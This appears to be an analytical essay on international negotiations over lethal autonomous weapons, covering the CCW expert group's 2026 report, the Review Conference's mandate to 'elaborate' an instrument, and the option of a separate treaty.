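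Statements made outside the General Assembly are a better guide to support for a treaty than votes in it. In Geneva in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Two months later, 156 voted for the resolution in committee. In November 2026, midway through the CCW's Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters, compared with 163 yes votes in New York the month before. The gap of 65 somewhat overstates the difference, because governments absent from Geneva have less occasion to state their position. Even so, 98 is the better measure of how many governments want binding rules, although, like the 163, it includes states that disagree about what those rules should prohibit.

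### New York or Geneva

Much of the opposition has been about the venue as well as the weapons. Russia, which voted against the resolution in the First Committee in 2023, called the Geneva expert group the "only and best forum" and said the resolution tried to undermine it. Russia argued that the group includes all the key states that research and build these systems, that it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, and that moving the subject to the UN would only divide the discussion. The United States voted for the resolution but made a similar case for the CCW, citing the diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise at its meetings. Iran, which abstained, wanted a definition of the weapons, thought human rights did not belong in the text, and objected to the mention of a meeting from which some states had been left out.

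Supporters of the Assembly argue that it includes nearly every state. In resolution 79/62, the Assembly cited its own "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". More than 60 UN members are outside the CCW and so have no vote on a protocol there, although the weapons could be used on their territory. A majority in the Assembly can also open negotiations over the objections of a few states. By contrast, the CCW parties agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment at their November 2026 conference in Geneva, after Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

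The Assembly has overridden objections of this kind before. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Cuba still objected in 2023, when its delegate to the First Committee called the vote "premature" and said the treaty favoured arms exporters. But China, which had abstained in 2013, joined the treaty in 2020, so a government that initially withholds support may accept the rules later.

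The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. The Assembly launched negotiations on it in 2016 without the nuclear powers, and by October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise the weapons over time, but it places no legal limit on any existing arsenal. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise not bind Russia, the United States or Israel if they refused to join, but it could bind the many middle-sized armies that buy or build such systems. Because these armies far outnumber the nuclear powers, the case for going ahead without the objectors is stronger than it was for nuclear weapons.

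By the end of 2025, the sponsors had not asked the Assembly to use this power. They had obtained a report and one round of talks, then deferred to the CCW while its expert group finished its mandate. In resolution 80/57 they also urged more countries to join the CCW. That would partly address the complaint about membership, but every new party could also block a protocol.

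## What states accepted in the Geneva negotiations of 2026

The General Assembly had deferred to an expert group in Geneva that had no power to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 the CCW parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". The elements were draft provisions, such as a definition or a prohibition, which might end up in a protocol or a political declaration, or might not be used at all. Because their legal status was left open, states that wanted a treaty could work on the same text as states that rejected one.

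The group met for ten days a year. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it after each round. Every paragraph stayed provisional until states agreed on the whole text, so a government could accept a phrase for two years and still strike it out on the last night of the talks.

On the final day of the September 2025 session, 42 CCW parties called for a move towards negotiations (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). In the call, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) later submitted as a working paper, they considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were ready to move towards such negotiations "within the CCW". The group included states with substantial armed forces, such as France, Germany,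 Italy and Pakistan. But they did not say in the paper that the instrument should be legally binding, and Britain, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign.

A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and 70 of them were CCW parties. Those 70 are 55 per cent of the 128 parties, but the consensus rule prevents a majority from opening negotiations.

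### The last week of the expert group

Some delegations had foreseen that much of the text could be lost in negotiation. In March 2026, Pakistan's delegate recalled that at the group's 2023 session, the chair was still asking delegates at one or two in the morning whether they could live with each passage, and "we ended up deleting almost everything" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Belgium asked for a report that would preserve the text without requiring every state to endorse every word.

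The last session opened on 31 August. That Thursday, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the paragraph's removal. France, Canada and South Korea could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

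Further deletions followed. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text intensively in the last 15 hours. Human Rights Watch also named the two countries among those that had weakened the text, and Austria complained publicly that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The group adopted its report by consensus. The report is dated Friday 4 September, although the meeting ended early on Saturday, because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a conference within its allotted time.

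### What changed in the text

The table compares the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 with the final report, as described or quoted by the chair, Human Rights Watch, and other participants and commentators.

| Provision | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator | Weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of doing so in a way that causes loss of life |
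| Use | Bans weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, including those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as it requires | Keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
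| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |

The new characterisation is wider in some respects. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), gave the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording covered "functionally integrated" components, and would have excluded the station because the battery can fire without its data. The new wording covers components that merely operate together. This could include much of a sensor network, and states might then have to review those sensors as they review weapons. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubted this.

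The chair stated for the record, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day, that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The reference to loss of life therefore narrows the text less than it seems to. On that reading, the warship's missile defence would count as a lethal autonomous weapon if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, even if the crew used it only against missiles. The characterisation also does not mention artificial intelligence, so it does not support Germany's distinction between automatic and autonomous systems.

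The chair also distinguished weapons by how their targets are assigned. A weapon appears to fall outside the characterisation if officers have picked out the particular enemy formation it is sent against, but it falls inside if they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon finds individual tanks itself.

The prohibitions changed less in principle, because even the December version banned the use only of weapons that humanitarian law already prohibits. It did not ban weapons that target people. The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer was short but important, because it was the main thing the prohibitions would have added to existing law.

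Human Rights Watch also listed the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words were not in the December text and entered the draft in 2026, so on this point the final report roughly matches the text of nine months earlier. The cut still matters because Guterres and the Red Cross had wanted to ban unpredictable weapons outright. According to the chair, the report kept a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon can be understood.

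### Whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon

On the second day of the final session, Bonnie Docherty asked states to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The chair and Türkiye's delegate afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", which links it only to judgment. That word order leaves room for the view, which Russia gave the Secretary-General in 2024, that a higher-level control system could intervene in place of an operator.

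Among the measures by which states "should" ensure control, the rolling text listed making sure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the measure even if nobody could deactivate it before then. The text contained no general duty to watch a weapon after launch or to be able to call off an attack. Human Rights Watch did not include the deactivation measure in its list of deletions, which suggests that it survived. But even in its December form, the measure was much weaker than what Mexico, Pakistan and Ireland had asked for, or the "timely intervention and deactivation" in the 2023 joint appeal.

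IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) reported that the two countries had also removed human review of targets selected by AI. The closest passage in the December text called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but it did not require a person to approve each target.

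### One report, several readings

The following week, delegates discussed the report at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said that the report's ambition was "quite below our expectations" but that agreement on core elements was no small achievement. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more discussion alone would not resolve the issues the group had failed to settle.

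Russia welcomed the same report but drew the opposite conclusion. It still believed that there was no case for new prohibitions and that each state should decide what form human control takes, and it wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain hoped for a new mandate that would command broad support and preserve the consensus. China wanted the parties to agree on a "mutually acceptable" mandate and favoured continuing to develop rules within the CCW.

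Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the word "must" in the report only restated obligations each state already had, and that the text should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The first point is a fair reading of the draft, which nowhere demanded constant control. Together, the three points show how little Türkiye thought it was conceding. Consensus on the elements was possible partly because governments could agree to the wording while recording different views of what it would oblige them to do.

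### The Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, quoted by Deen, said the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

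Much of the drafting thus took place behind closed doors. The fullest account is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of his reporting on Russian motives relies on hallway conversations, but Rauf and news reports confirm the main points of the outcome.

Treaty supporters had two timetables. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. Løvold counted about a dozen supporters for that deadline. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, according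 to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Løvold wrote that by Thursday evening the operative parts of the 2028 proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others wanted the text mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

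On Friday afternoon, a compromise text proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that meant. Overnight, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

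On Saturday 21 November, the parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. They left open whether the instrument will be binding and what it will contain, although Guterres had requested binding rules, with prohibitions and restrictions, on the opening day.

Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible, but all the objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia. After Russia refused to negotiate, the United States didn't need to refuse too, so it is unclear whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate on its own.

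### Progress or failure

A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Another, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, said a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

The new mandate is to produce an instrument, whereas the old one was to formulate elements of one. The parties also kept the two-year timetable that the majority had proposed. The verb "elaborate" is stronger than the argument over it implies. In 2019 the General Assembly used it in resolution 74/247, sponsored by Russia, to set up the committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate lost the word "protocol", which was more damaging than the change of verb.

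Campaigners considered the outcome a failure. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), subtitled "Enough is enough", urged supporters of a treaty to take the issue elsewhere. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The campaigners object more to the decision rule than to the wording. Any party can block the instrument in 2028, as it could have blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026, and a state that opposes a treaty can attend the talks for two years without declaring its opposition.

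The group cut the elements in the September text heavily to reach consensus, even though they had no legal force. Governments that resisted the word "reliable" in a non-binding report are unlikely to accept it in a protocol unless their policies change. The mandate does keep Russia, the United States and China in the talks, which will be useful if one of them changes course.

### A treaty outside the CCW

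States have twice negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW in similar circumstances. In May 1996, the CCW parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a full ban, which they did that December. In November 2006, a CCW Review Conference declined to open negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty. Norway then began separate talks, and states adopted a ban in May 2008.

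Both treaties were negotiated quickly because governments that rejected the aim could not veto the text. They were also stronger, banning production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise restore the paragraph on manufacture, ban weapons that target people, and require that a human be able to stop an attack. None of these provisions looks attainable by consensus in Geneva.

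China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, after both sides had used them. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Four of the five had abstained in a 2024 General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons.

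Supporters of the nuclear ban hope that stigma will influence states outside it, but stigma may work less well against autonomous weapons. A landmine is recognisable when someone digs it up, whereas a drone flown by a pilot one week may select its own targets the next, after a software update. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the pilot or the software had selected a target, and a government has little reason to fear stigma if nobody can detect its use of autonomous weapons.

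A separate treaty can also make a weaker but wider agreement harder to reach. In 2011 the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted some of these weapons. About 50 states, many of them members of the stronger treaty, opposed the protocol because it would have legitimised munitions that treaty had banned, and the talks collapsed.

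As a possible middle course, a majority of the parties to the CCW can use its Article 8 to call a conference, to which all states are invited, to consider a new protocol. Seventy parties supported negotiations in September, more than the 65 required. But under the article, such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia might still block the protocol after it has been negotiated.

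It is also uncertain how many states would negotiate outside the CCW, since the 42 states that offered to negotiate in 2025 offered to do so within the convention. If Germany, Pakistan and others did not join a separate treaty, it would cover fewer of the larger armies.
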